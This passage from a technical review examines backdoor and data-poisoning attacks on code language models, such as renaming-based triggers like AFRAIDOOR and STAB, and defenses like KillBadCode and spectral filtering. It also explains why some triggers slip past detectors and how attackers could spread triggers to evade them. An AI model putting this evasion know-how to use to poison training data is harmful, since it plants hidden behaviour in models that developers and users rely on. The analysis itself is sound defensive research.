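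Some options between masking one name and masking all of them take less computation. A defender could measure the change in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence. In the illustration, masking one name lowers the confidence by 0.013 but the log-odds by 0.97, a sixth of the trigger's total effect. This would reveal the names' influence, although six equal scores would still pass CodePurify's entropy test.

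A defender could also mask the most influential name, leave it masked, and repeat the search among the rest until the label changes. For the six equal names, that takes 20 runs of the model, instead of the six needed to mask each name once. But clean functions will also change label after enough masking, so the defender would need to know how many names that usually takes. An attacker who knew about the search could spread the trigger over more names, up to the number of variables in the function. Masking a few names has the best chance of exposing AFRAIDOOR in short functions, which usually have few variables and where the attack already works less well.

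## 2025: Defenses that look for unnatural code

Occlusion defenses struggle when many names affect the suspect model the way a trigger does. A detector can instead test whether the code itself is unnatural, without using the suspect model. ONION did this one program at a time, with little success against renamed variables. KillBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, adds up the same kind of evidence over a whole dataset. A developer runs it on the training data before fine-tuning. It needs some clean code in the same programming language, but no trained model, labels or estimate of the poisoning rate.

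### How KillBadCode works

1. Train a 4-gram language model on about 2,000 clean programs. A 4-gram model counts short sequences of tokens and uses the counts to predict each token from the three before it.
2. Split every program in the suspect dataset into tokens, using the tokenizer of CodeLlama (a large open model for code), and compute the program's cross-entropy under the 4-gram model.
3. Delete one token, compute the cross-entropy again and put the token back. Do this for every token. If the cross-entropy fell, record the token and the size of the drop.
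4. For each distinct token, add up its drops across the dataset.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as the suspected trigger.
6. Discard every program that contains any of the ten.

Cross-entropy measures how unpredictable a program is. For a program s with tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

H(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | tᵢ₋₃, tᵢ₋₂, tᵢ₋₁)

and a token's total is the sum of max(0, H(s) − H(s without the token)) over every place where the token occurs. The last step discards whole programs because a program without its trigger would keep the attacker's label, and the developer would then train on a mislabeled example.

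Adding up the drops matters because an ordinary token can look worse than the trigger in any one program. Sun and colleagues show a case in which deleting `hex`, a harmless token, helped a program's predictability more than deleting the trigger `rb`. Over the whole dataset, the total for `rb` was far larger. The table uses invented numbers for a dataset with 500 poisoned programs:

| Token | Programs affected | Drop in each | Total |
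|---|---|---|---|
| `rb`, the same in all poisoned programs | 500 | 0.02 | 10 |
| `rb`, one of five tokens used in turn | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| `hex`, an oddity in clean code | 10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| `disk`, chosen by a search for some programs | 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The totals include only drops, so a common token that usually makes code more predictable can still get a large total from the places where it doesn't. KillBadCode also has no threshold and always picks ten tokens, so it discards programs even from a clean dataset, and a developer can't tell from its output whether the dataset was poisoned.

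### Why a simple model worked better

Sun and colleagues compared three language models on a defect-detection dataset poisoned with the `rb` trigger.

| Language model | Recall (%) | Clean programs flagged (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 100 | 3.81 | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.87 | 65.24 | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 100 | 92.87 | 21 hours 18 minutes |

With CodeLlama, the detector found all the poisoned programs only because it flagged nearly every program. With CodeBERT, it flagged a larger share of the clean programs than of the poisoned ones.

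Their explanation is that a 4-gram model has only three tokens of context and no counts for a token absent from its training code, so a strange token sharply disturbs its predictions. A transformer can use the rest of the program, so one extra token hardly changes its predictions. Their measurements fit this. Under the 4-gram model, `rb` had an average perplexity score of 0.0490, about 12 times that of the next token. Under CodeBERT it scored 0.0009, lower than ordinary tokens such as `Context` and `Map`. With CodeBERT, common tokens therefore probably fill most of the ten places, and discarding every program that contains one of them removes most of the dataset.

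KillBadCode is also sensitive to the tokenizer. Replacing CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's cut average recall on defect detection from 100% to 8.4%, while the detector still flagged 14.5% of the clean programs. The paper attributes this to CodeBERT's coarser tokens, which can hide a trigger inside a longer token. That is a good explanation for a suffix like `rb`, but it fits dead code less well, because a dead-code statement consists mostly of whole words and recall on the fixed statement also fell, to 8.3%. A developer who changes only the tokenizer could end up with a detector that flags clean programs more often than poisoned ones.

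### Results in its own evaluation

Sun and colleagues tested five triggers on four tasks, poisoning 1% of the training data each time. The tasks were defect detection in C, clone detection and program repair in Java, and code search in Python. Two triggers came from BadCode, an attack that attaches a short token to a function or variable name. One version always uses the same token, and the other picks one of five for each program. The other three were the fixed and grammar dead-code triggers from 2020, and CodePoisoner's trigger, which changes an identifier to a name chosen in advance.

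Recall was 100% in all 20 combinations. The detector's cost, the share of clean programs it discarded, varied much more:

| Trigger | Defects (%) | Clones (%) | Search (%) | Repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attached token | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| One of five attached tokens | 5.2 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Fixed dead code | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Grammar dead code | 14.9 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
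| Renaming to a chosen name | 23.4 | 15.6 | 20.3 | 3.8 |

The 20 entries average 6.8%, although the abstract gives 8.30%. On average, about three times as many clean programs were lost with the grammar trigger as with the fixed statement, and about six times as many with renaming. A likely reason is that the tokenizer splits a replacement name into common pieces. Ye and colleagues' example, `ret_var_`, contains `ret` and `var`, which also appear in many clean programs.

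The paper's precision figures are far too high for 1% poisoning. For the single attached token on defect detection, it reports a precision of 96.42%, but with 1% of the programs poisoned, 100% recall and 3.81% of the clean programs flagged, precision should be about 21%. The reported value would be right if half the programs were poisoned. For the renaming trigger on the same task, precision should be about 4% instead of the reported 77.56%, because KillBadCode would have discarded about 5,100 clean programs to remove 219 poisoned ones.

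Losing so much clean data did little harm to performance. After filtering and retraining, CodeBERT's average accuracy on defect detection was 61.65%, against 61.90% without the defense, and results on the other tasks changed just as little. To recover some of the discarded programs, Sun and colleagues suggest training a model on the filtered data, using it to predict labels for the discarded programs, and restoring those whose original label matches the prediction. This lowered the false positive rate but took extra time. It would be harder to use for summarization, where a model rarely reproduces a description word for word.

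They also ran triggered inputs through models trained only on clean data, a comparison the AFRAIDOOR paper did not include. On defect detection, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time without a defense, 33.5% after filtering and 30.8% on a clean model, so filtering removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. On clone detection, it succeeded 4.0% of the time after filtering and 1.6% on a clean model.

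One result on program repair conflicts with the reported recall. The attack trained models to write a small malicious function, which a clean model never wrote. The detector reportedly removed every poisoned program, but the model retrained after filtering out one-of-five tokens still wrote the function for 15.18% of the triggered inputs. Either some poison remained or one of the two numbers is wrong.

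### A trigger must be unnatural and must recur

KillBadCode succeeds when the trigger's tokens are unnatural enough that deleting them makes code more predictable, and when the same tokens appear in many poisoned programs. If they appear in only a few, their totals are too small to reach the top ten.

A fixed dead-code statement satisfies both, because its tokens are in every poisoned program and have nothing to do with the code around them. Sun and colleagues checked whether dead code written by programmers would look just as strange, using a small sample of 20 clean programs with such code and 20 poisoned ones. The perplexity score for dead code was −0.267 in the clean programs and 0.150 in the poisoned ones. Sun and colleagues explain that a programmer's dead code usually fits its context.

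Grammar triggers repeat less than fixed ones, but still enough to be detected, because each calls one of the same five functions. If all five function names are among the ten flagged tokens, recall is 100%. But clean programs also call `sqrt` or `exp`, which may be why the grammar trigger led to more false positives than the fixed one.

AFRAIDOOR may not meet either condition. Most of its names probably appear many times in the ordinary code used to train a 4-gram model. Deleting a name also tends to break the syntax, as it did with ONION, and KillBadCode records nothing when a deletion makes the program less predictable.

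Recurrence limits recall, which can't exceed the share of poisoned programs that contain at least one flagged token. Suppose the search spread its choices evenly over 200 names and each function received four of them. Even if all ten flagged tokens were trigger names, only about 19% of the poisoned functions would contain a flagged token. Real choices are surely less even, which helps the defender. Flagging more tokens would help too, but Sun and colleagues found that going beyond ten raised the false positive rate without improving recall on their own attacks.

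They also argue that an attacker can't simply switch to natural triggers. The token `get` appears in 61.48% of the Python functions in their code-search dataset. Using it as a trigger keeps the code predictable, but the backdoor is weak because `get` already occurs with many different outputs. This limits an attacker who uses the same token everywhere, but AFRAIDOOR largely avoids the problem by choosing a combination of names for each program.

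A filter also doesn't help when ordinary names mislead a model without any poisoning. Chen and colleagues applied KillBadCode to clean training data and then tested triggers made of natural identifiers. On defect detection, the attack success rate rose from 37.7% to 43.6% for CodeBERT and fell from 68.1% to 62.5% for UniXcoder. The training data contained no poisoned programs, so these results are little evidence of how well KillBadCode detects them.

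### Input-specific triggers

Sun and colleagues did not test AFRAIDOOR, but the 2026 paper *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* did. It also tested its own attack, STAB, which renames variables too but chooses names meant to work across datasets. The experiments cover method naming and summarization on three Python datasets, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The paper labels its defense results as CodeT5 results, but KillBadCode runs before training, so its recall should be the same for any victim model.

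Recall was at least 99.99% on the fixed and grammar triggers in every case, but between 22.7% and 29.3% on AFRAIDOOR and between 18.5% and 24.0% on STAB.

These figures need a comparison with chance, and the paper reports only recall R and the F1 score. Precision follows from the two:

P = F1 · R / (2R − F1)

With 5% of the data poisoned, the share of all programs flagged is 0.05 · R / P. That share is also the chance recall. For method naming on Py150, a collection of Python files from GitHub, the results are:

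| Trigger | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | All programs flagged (%) | Clean programs discarded (%) | Recall ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 99.99 | 40.42 | 25.3 | 19.7 | 15.5 | 5.1 |
| Grammar | 99.99 | 39.55 | 24.7 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 4.9 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 27.20 | 14.40 | 9.8 | 13.9 | 13.2 | 2.0 |
| STAB | 23.02 | 9.77 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 18.3 | 1.2 |

Only the recall and F1 columns are published. The other columns are calculated from averages over attacks from three surrogate datasets. The ratios are approximate because an average of F1 scores is not the same as the F1 computed from average precision and recall.

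Even where KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample, it also discarded about 15% of the clean code. It was about twice as good as random selection at finding AFRAIDOOR's poisoned samples, and only about 1.2 times as good at finding STAB's. Filtering would have lowered the poisoned share of the training set from 5% to about 4.2% for AFRAIDOOR and 4.7% for STAB, which is still far more than a backdoor needs.

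The same calculation for all six settings gives:

| Task and dataset | AFRAIDOOR recall (%) | ÷ chance | STAB recall (%) | ÷ chance | Clean code discarded with the fixed trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, Py150 | 27.2 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 1.2 | 15.5 |
| Naming, CodeSearchNet | 25.4 | 1.6 | 21.3 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Naming, PyTorrent | 29.3 | 2.1 | 24.0 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| Summarization, Py150 | 24.2 | 1.6 | 19.9 | 0.9 | 19.3 |
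| Summarization, CodeSearchNet | 22.7 | 1.4 | 18.5 | 0.9 | 15.9 |
| Summarization, PyTorrent | 26.2 | 1.7 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 17.3 |

KillBadCode was close to useless against STAB on summarization, and slightly worse than guessing in two settings. Renaming itself could cause this. If the flagged tokens are mostly oddities from clean code, a program whose variables have been renamed is less likely to contain one.

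The STAB paper attributes AFRAIDOOR's higher detection rates to its search, which optimizes each name separately and tends to produce similar patterns. That would be an example of the recurrence condition, but the paper doesn't report how often each name occurs or include an experiment that separates recurrence from unnaturalness. Reporting where the most frequent trigger names ranked among KillBadCode's totals would separate the two. A longer list would catch more of the poison if those names ranked just outside the top ten, but no list length would help if their totals were near zero.

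The false positive rates are hard to reconcile with those from 2025. With fixed dead code in CodeSearchNet Python functions, Sun and colleagues discarded 3.1% of the clean programs, while the STAB experiments imply rates of 12.8% and 15.9%. The higher poisoning rate probably isn't the cause, because when Sun and colleagues raised poisoning from 1% to 5% in a program repair test, the false positive rate rose only from 1.25% to 1.80%. A different clean sample or implementation could explain the gap.

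### Would a better judge of names notice?

AFRAIDOOR may evade a 4-gram model only because that model is poor at evaluating names. The failure of CodeBERT and CodeLlama inside KillBadCode is weak evidence against this explanation. That experiment used the larger models only to score predictability, not to assess whether a name suited its variable.

In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind CodePurify, collected more than 50,000 programs in which one of four attacks had renamed identifiers and caused a model to make a mistake. They had GPT-4 rate how natural the names were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 1.16 and 1.18 for two of the attacks, 2.33 for another, and 1.94 for ALERT, which is designed to choose names that suit their context.

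They also compared automatic measures with ratings by six programmers. Perplexity had a rank correlation of only −0.06 with the human ratings, while a 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on GPT-4's ratings reached 0.67. If perplexity barely matches what people find unnatural in a name, ONION and KillBadCode may have failed on renamed variables because they rely on perplexity, not because the names looked natural.

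The evidence is indirect, however. The four attacks rename identifiers at test time to fool an unpoisoned model. They don't include AFRAIDOOR, though its names could well be as odd. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 saw the original program next to the altered one and was told that the altered one was adversarial. A developer filtering a dataset has only one version of each function and doesn't know whether anyone changed it.

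The fine-tuned model comes closer to that situation. When Mu and colleagues gave it clean programs and counted ratings of 2 or lower as alarms, it wrongly flagged 3.9% of them in vulnerability detection, 6.1% in clone detection and 9.5% in summarization. Whether this defense is worth having depends on how many renamed programs it would catch without the original for comparison, which their tables don't show. If it caught 80% of AFRAIDOOR's poison in a summarization dataset with 5% poisoning, it would flag 13% of the data and catch about six times as much poison as flagging the same amount at random. That would be far better than KillBadCode's 1.4 to 1.7 times. If it caught only 30%, it would do about 2.9 times as well as chance.

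Cost would not be much of an obstacle for a dataset of ordinary size. At the quoted GPT-4 price of $0.03 per thousand tokens, reading 300,000 functions of 300 tokens each would cost about $2,700, not counting the instructions and the answers. This kind of judge also wouldn't depend on the trigger recurring, since it rates each program separately.

The two studies disagree about how well human readers can spot the triggers. The three engineers recruited by Yang and colleagues found almost none of the AFRAIDOOR functions. Ye and colleagues recruited 20 people with computer science backgrounds, taught half of them about backdoors in image models and half about backdoors in language models, and had them look for several kinds of trigger. The first group found 58% of the AFRAIDOOR samples and the second found 75%, and the readers sometimes found the names incongruous. But Ye and colleagues describe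 their samples as balanced, whereas only about 4% of the functions in Yang and colleagues' 2023 study were poisoned. A reader who marks half of a balanced set at random will find about half of the poisoned samples, so 58% may be only slightly better than guessing. The 75% is stronger evidence that readers can spot the trigger, though it also depends on how many clean functions those readers marked.

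## 2025 to 2026: How detector settings change the verdict

The obvious objection to AFRAIDOOR's spectral results is that its renaming triggers may have evaded only a weak version of the detector. Yang and colleagues scored programs using CodeBERT's encoder output and one to three singular vectors. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had settled on ten vectors, and in one of their experiments, changing the representation of the same poisoned data raised recall from 17.6% to 96.9%.

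Yang and colleagues don't report an important setting for the spectral test, namely how they combined CodeBERT's output into the single vector per program that the test needs. The encoder produces a vector for each of 256 token positions, and for activation clustering they joined these end to end. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models*, which runs the spectral test on CodeT5, reduces each program to 768 numbers.

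Joining the token vectors could make renaming triggers harder to detect than dead-code triggers, because each token position gets its own coordinates. A dead statement at the top of each function changes the same coordinates every time, while renamed variables appear at different positions in each function, so their effects are scattered across coordinates. Averaging over positions would remove that difference, but there is no published comparison of joining and averaging.

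Results in the AFRAIDOOR paper also differ between tables. For summarization at 5% poisoning, when the detector removes 1.5 times as many functions as were poisoned, average recall is 6.87% in the main results but 20.62% in a table on poisoning rates. In that second table, recall rises from 2.66% to 20.62% when the removal ratio goes from 1 to 1.5, so the similar jump in the main results, from 1.16% to 15.4%, is less likely to be a misprint than it seemed.

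### The same defense, 252 times

Le and colleagues varied the settings systematically. They used Python summarization data from CodeSearchNet and almost the same target sentence as Yang and colleagues. Their nine scenarios combined fixed, grammar and AFRAIDOOR-style triggers with poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. In each scenario they tried 28 settings:

- seven numbers of singular vectors, k = 1, 2, 3, 10, 15, 20 and 50
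- representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5
- a removal share of 10% or 15%

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, after the defense under the standard setting (k = 10 and removal of 1.5 times the poisoning rate) and under the best setting found.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Standard setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25 | 28.07 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100 | 42.11 |
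| Grammar | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Grammar | 5% | 100 | 4.29 |
| Grammar | 10% | 100 | 99.02 |
| AFRAIDOOR-style | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| AFRAIDOOR-style | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| AFRAIDOOR-style | 10% | 38.95 | 13.68 |

With the dead-code grammar trigger at 5% poisoning, the same defense either fails completely or nearly eliminates the attack, depending on its settings. Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67%, which is the mean drop in percentage points over the six scenarios at 5% and 10% poisoning. Over all nine scenarios, the mean drop is 27.8 points.

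These gains are an upper limit on what tuning can achieve, because Le and colleagues picked each best setting after seeing which one stopped the attack, which a defender can't do. Picking the lowest of 28 noisy results also makes the best setting look better than it would on a new run.

The results are probably noisy, since the published rates look like fractions of small totals. The three fixed-trigger rates other than 0 and 100 equal 16, 24 and 56 out of 57, and the AFRAIDOOR-style rates at 10% poisoning equal 13 and 37 out of 95. The formula counts only triggered inputs that the detector missed, so the totals could well be that low.

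Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poisoning. Going from 10 vectors to 50 lowered the success rate from 25% to 12.5% for the AFRAIDOOR-style trigger and from 100% to 50% for the grammar trigger, while the fixed trigger stayed at 100%. If only eight inputs got past the detector, the drop for the AFRAIDOOR-style trigger is a difference of one input. The cleaned training sets contained practically the same share of poison with either setting, so better filtering can't explain either drop.

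### Which recommendations hold up

Le and colleagues recommend using many singular vectors when the poisoning rate is low and few when it is high. The evidence for using many at low rates is strong. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 97.8% of the time on average when k was 3 or less, and 10.8% when it was 10 or more. This agrees with the variance argument from the 2020 section. The tuning objection therefore applies most strongly to the AFRAIDOOR results at 0.5% and 1% poisoning, including the grammar trigger's 0% recall.

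The second half of the recommendation has little support. Using fewer vectors lowered the average success rate from 82.2% to 75.9% at 5% poisoning and from 91.7% to 90.1% at 10%, but the 95% confidence intervals extend 6 to 12 points on either side of each average.

A larger removal share helped more, lowering the average from 78.4% to 67.3%. Le and colleagues describe this as a 24.45% reduction, but it is 11 points, or a relative drop of about 14%. The amount of data removed is unclear, because they label the options 10% and 15%, yet the standard setting removes 15% of the data only when 10% is poisoned. If the labels are shares of the whole dataset, the defender at 1% poisoning removed 10 to 15 times as many programs as the attacker had poisoned, which is a generous allowance.

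Le and colleagues conclude that CodeBERT representations work better against dead code and CodeT5 representations against renaming. Against the AFRAIDOOR-style trigger, the average success rate was 71.1% with CodeT5 and 81.8% with CodeBERT, with intervals of about ±29 and ±20 points. Those intervals are too wide to choose between the two models. The comparison also can't cover all 252 runs, because its overall average is 89%, while the figures for vectors and for removal share both average 73%.

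The two representations seem to miss different programs. Le and colleagues examined a sample of AFRAIDOOR-style functions at 10% poisoning. With CodeBERT, the missed functions were longer on average than the caught ones (118 versus 91 tokens). With CodeT5, they were shorter (41 versus 120 tokens). A defender could remove whatever either representation flags, but Le and colleagues did not test this combination.

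The choice of model also mattered in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), though a different model did better. The paper applied the spectral test to poisoned code without any explicit trigger. At 20% poisoning, the F1 score was 0.34 with CodeT5+ and 0.02 with CodeBERT, whose best score at any poisoning rate was 0.07. Flagging 30% of the data at random when 20% is poisoned gives an F1 of 0.24, so CodeT5+ was somewhat better than guessing and CodeBERT was far worse.

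### A better measure than recall

Le and colleagues propose replacing recall with negative predictive value (NPV), the share of the retained data that is clean. If e is the poisoning rate, r the share of data removed and R the recall, then

NPV = 1 − e(1 − R) / (1 − r)

Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of retained samples that are clean, is a better guide than recall to whether a backdoor survives. A detector with 90% recall leaves about 0.1% poison in the retained data when the attacker poisoned 1% of the dataset, but more than 1% when the attacker poisoned 10%. Across all runs, NPV had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how well the defense suppressed the attack, compared with 0.31 for recall.

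However, at a fixed poisoning rate, NPV as defined by the formula depends almost entirely on recall, because 1 − r is either 0.90 or 0.85. The two measures should therefore rank the settings almost identically. They do at 1% poisoning, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.86. At 5%, the published correlations are 0.57 for NPV and −0.05 for recall, a gap the definitions can't easily explain. One of the two measures may have been calculated differently from its formula.

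NPV is useful for researchers, but a defender can't compute it without knowing which programs are poisoned. The defender also needs the poisoning rate to choose k, but doesn't know it. Le and colleagues suggest estimating it by comparing the model's test score with published benchmarks. Poisoned test examples are very easy for a poisoned model, so an unexpectedly high score suggests a high poisoning rate. This works only if the test data are poisoned and a published score exists for the same task.

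### Did the renaming triggers become detectable?

Le and colleagues don't publish recall for the AFRAIDOOR-style trigger, but it can be calculated from NPV. At 5% poisoning and the 15% removal setting, their best NPV was 99.67% for this trigger, 99.69% for the grammar trigger and 99.83% for the fixed one. The formula gives recalls of about 94%, 95% and 97%. If the removal setting means 1.5 times the poisoning rate, these recalls change by less than a percentage point.

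For the same task and poisoning rate, Yang and colleagues detected 1.4% to 6.9% of AFRAIDOOR's poisoned examples on average, and their highest published detection rate was 20.6%. If both sets of experiments are sound, most of the apparent stealth on summarization came from the setup, not the triggers.

Extra vectors are an obvious candidate. The standard setting, with k = 10, already reduced the AFRAIDOOR-style attack to 0% at 5% poisoning, and its changes in BLEU are identical to the best setting's, so the two are probably the same run. But when Yang and colleagues went from one vector to three on summarization, recall at the larger removal ratio fell from 15.4% to 2.4%. Running their poisoned dataset with ten vectors would test this simply, and their supplementary spreadsheet of full detection results may already include that result.

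The attack success rates also conflict. Yang and colleagues report that after the defense, fixed triggers succeeded 8% of the time on summarization and AFRAIDOOR succeeded 93% of the time. Le and colleagues, using the standard setting, found 98% for fixed triggers and 0% for AFRAIDOOR.

The two definitions of ASR-D could explain the fixed-trigger results. If the backdoor survived retraining and the detector caught 92% of the triggered test inputs, ASR-D would be 8% by Yang's formula and 100% by Le's. This supports the suspicion that filtering the training data didn't remove the fixed-trigger backdoor in 2023.

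The difference in definitions can't explain the gap for AFRAIDOOR, because Le's formula divides by fewer inputs, which would raise the 93% and widen the gap. The two groups must therefore have used different detectors or different poisoned data.

Le and colleagues also argue that input-specific triggers need more poison to work. After they cleaned a dataset with 5% poisoning, about 0.33% AFRAIDOOR-style poison remained, and the attack never succeeded. A fixed-trigger attack succeeded 28% of the time with only 0.17% poison. If this holds more widely, varying the trigger makes an attack more vulnerable to partial filtering, even if each poisoned program is harder to find.

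### A detector that misses the easy trigger

The spectral defense did much worse in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, which introduced STAB. The table shows the percent recall of the spectral defense and ONION at 5% poisoning. The number in parentheses is recall divided by chance recall, calculated from the published recall and F1 scores as in the previous section.

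| Task and dataset | Spectral, fixed | Spectral, AFRAIDOOR | ONION, fixed | ONION, AFRAIDOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, Py150 | 32.5 (2.8) | 8.3 (0.8) | 38.7 (3.1) | 11.5 (1.0) |
| Naming, CodeSearchNet | 35.8 (3.0) | 9.7 (0.9) | 42.3 (3.5) | 13.8 (1.2) |
| Naming, PyTorrent | 38.9 (3.2) | 11.2 (1.1) | 45.7 (3.7) | 15.9 (1.4) |
| Summarization, Py150 | 15.8 (1.3) | 2.5 (0.3) | 19.3 (1.7) | 3.7 (0.3) |
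| Summarization, CodeSearchNet | 18.3 (1.6) | 3.1 (0.3) | 22.7 (1.9) | 4.6 (0.4) |
| Summarization, PyTorrent | 21.7 (1.8) | 4.2 (0.4) | 25.3 (2.2) | 5.8 (0.5) |

The spectral test's recall on AFRAIDOOR was near chance for method naming and well below chance for summarization. But the test also found only 16% to 39% of the fixed-trigger poison, whereas Yang and colleagues had found 89% to 95% on average while removing a smaller share of the data. Because the test missed most copies of one repeated statement, its low recall on AFRAIDOOR can't show much about how stealthy the subtler triggers are.

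Several differences between the two sets of experiments could explain the gap:

| Setting | AFRAIDOOR tests | STAB tests | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 5% | 5% | No |
| Share of data removed | 5% or 7.5% | About 11% to 12% (calculated) | No, a larger share should raise recall |
| Representation | CodeBERT encoder output | Not stated; the victim was CodeT5 | Possibly |
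| Singular vectors | 1 to 3 | "Multiple", number not stated | Possibly |
| CodeSearchNet training functions | 300,000 | 150,000 | Possibly |
| Average length on CodeSearchNet, in tokens | 124 for naming, 129 for summarization | 255 for naming, 180 for summarization | Possibly |

Both papers publish their training-set sizes and function lengths, so those differences are confirmed. The difference in representation is likely but unconfirmed, and the number of vectors can't be compared. No experiment shows which of these caused the lower recall.

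Function length is a weak explanation. A dozen trigger tokens are a smaller part of a longer function, so they should shift an averaged representation less and be harder to detect. But in the STAB experiments, the detector found about twice as much of the poison in the naming functions as in the summarization functions, even though the naming functions were longer.

The ONION results are odd in a similar way. ONION scores the code itself, so an identical dead statement should stand out about equally in both tasks, but recall on summarization was only about half that on naming. The paper doesn't describe how ONION's word scores were converted into a decision about a whole program. Its recall figures also can't be compared with the ONION results from Yang and colleagues, who counted trigger tokens.

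In the STAB experiments, only KillBadCode caught nearly all the fixed-trigger poison, so its low recall on AFRAIDOOR is much better evidence of stealth than the spectral and ONION results.

### What to fix before a stress test

An experimenter should choose the detector's settings before seeing how it performs on the attack under test. For the spectral defense, these settings are the model and layer, the method for combining token vectors into one representation, the number of singular vectors, and the share of data to remove. The removal share should not depend on the true poisoning rate. If a setting has no obvious value, the experimenter can tune it on one group of attacks and report results on another.

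Every test also needs an easy trigger as a control, such as a repeated dead statement, planted in the same dataset at the same rate. If the detector can't find the control far more often than chance, its failure to find renamed variables is uninformative. By this standard, the 2023 spectral test was informative at 5% poisoning, while the 2026 one was not. A defender can use the same control by planting known triggers in a copy of the data and adjusting the detector until it finds them.

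Finding the easy trigger is only a minimum requirement, however. The 2023 detector found that trigger on summarization but still missed nearly all of AFRAIDOOR's poison. Settings tuned only on dead code may therefore be wrong for renaming. The attacks used for tuning should include renamed variables, with the new names chosen using a different surrogate model from the one used to create the attack under test.

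## 2025 to 2026: Triggers that transfer between datasets or rewrite code structure

AFRAIDOOR's surrogate was trained on the same data as its victims, an advantage few real attackers would have. In February 2026, *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* measured how much the attack depends on it. In its experiments, the attacker trains a surrogate on one dataset of Python functions, and the victim fine-tunes on another, in which 5% of the functions are poisoned.

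The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for method naming with PLBART as the victim. STAB is the paper's own renaming attack.

| Surrogate's data | Py150 victim: AFRAIDOOR | Py150 victim: STAB | CodeSearchNet victim: AFRAIDOOR | CodeSearchNet victim: STAB | PyTorrent victim: AFRAIDOOR | PyTorrent victim: STAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 86.2 | 94.4 | 72.3 | 79.0 |
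| CodeSearchNet | 65.6 | 76.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| PyTorrent | 63.3 | 76.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

(The published caption has surrogate and victim the wrong way round, but the published headings and averages agree with this layout.)

When the surrogate model was trained on a different dataset from the victim, AFRAIDOOR's success rate against Py150 victims fell from 76% to between 63% and 66%, while STAB's stayed near 77%. Across the whole table, mismatched data lowered AFRAIDOOR's success rate by an average of 7.7 points and STAB's by 0.5. With matched data, the two attacks had nearly equal success rates.

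The objection to AFRAIDOOR is therefore sound, but the attack still works on most inputs when the surrogate and victim train on different datasets. The victim's dataset also mattered more than the surrogate's. AFRAIDOOR did better against CodeSearchNet victims with surrogates trained on other datasets (86% and 91%) than against Py150 victims with a surrogate trained on Py150 (76%). The amount of poison can't explain this, because PyTorrent victims trained on the most poisoned functions and were nearly as hard to attack as Py150 victims, which trained on the fewest.

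### How STAB chooses names

STAB changes how the attacker trains the surrogate and how the search picks names. Training moves a model's weights to a point where the loss is low. Around a sharp minimum, a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, while around a flat one the loss hardly changes. The STAB paper argues that names chosen with a surrogate at a sharp minimum exploit quirks of its training data, whereas a flat minimum reflects patterns common to code in general. It therefore trains the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimization, which repeats four steps:

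1. Compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Move the weights a small fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and take a training step with the new gradient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small move raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.90 at one setting of the weights and from 0.12 to 0.15 at another. Ordinary training favors the first setting, and sharpness-aware training favors the second.

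STAB chooses the names together, whereas AFRAIDOOR picks each one separately. It gives every position of every variable a probability distribution over the possible names. It then feeds the surrogate a weighted blend of those names, measures the loss and adjusts all the distributions together, repeating these steps 100 times. Finally, it draws one name for each variable and replaces every occurrence with it.

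The loss that guides this search is

L = L_attack + 0.1 · (L_consistency + L_diversity)

L_attack is low when the surrogate model produces the target. L_consistency pushes all positions of one variable toward the same name, and L_diversity pushes different variables in a function toward different names. No term depends on a detector, so STAB's attacker is no more adaptive than AFRAIDOOR's.

The paper says the diversity term also improves stealth by avoiding repetitive patterns. But the term only compares variables within one function, so the loss doesn't stop the search from choosing the same names for thousands of functions, which is the repetition that KillBadCode looks for.

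### How large the lead is

The STAB paper reports that STAB leads AFRAIDOOR by 12.4% across datasets. Averaging only the mismatched pairs in its transfer table gives a lead of 7.1 to 7.9 points, depending on the victim model and the task. The lead is close to the reported figure only for Py150 victims, at 11.2 to 12.3 points, and is 2.9 to 7.1 points on the other two datasets.

After filtering with KillBadCode, STAB had an average ASR-D of 73.2%, while fixed and grammar triggers fell to zero. KillBadCode found only slightly more of STAB's poisoned samples than random selection would have, so the backdoor was almost certain to survive retraining.

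The paper also removed STAB's two changes one at a time. These are averages over both tasks and all three victim datasets, for PLBART:

| Version | ASR (%) | ASR-D (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STAB | 85.1 | 78.3 | 6.8 |
| Ordinary surrogate training | 81.6 | 74.7 | 6.9 |
| Names chosen one by one | 82.9 | 76.8 | 6.1 |

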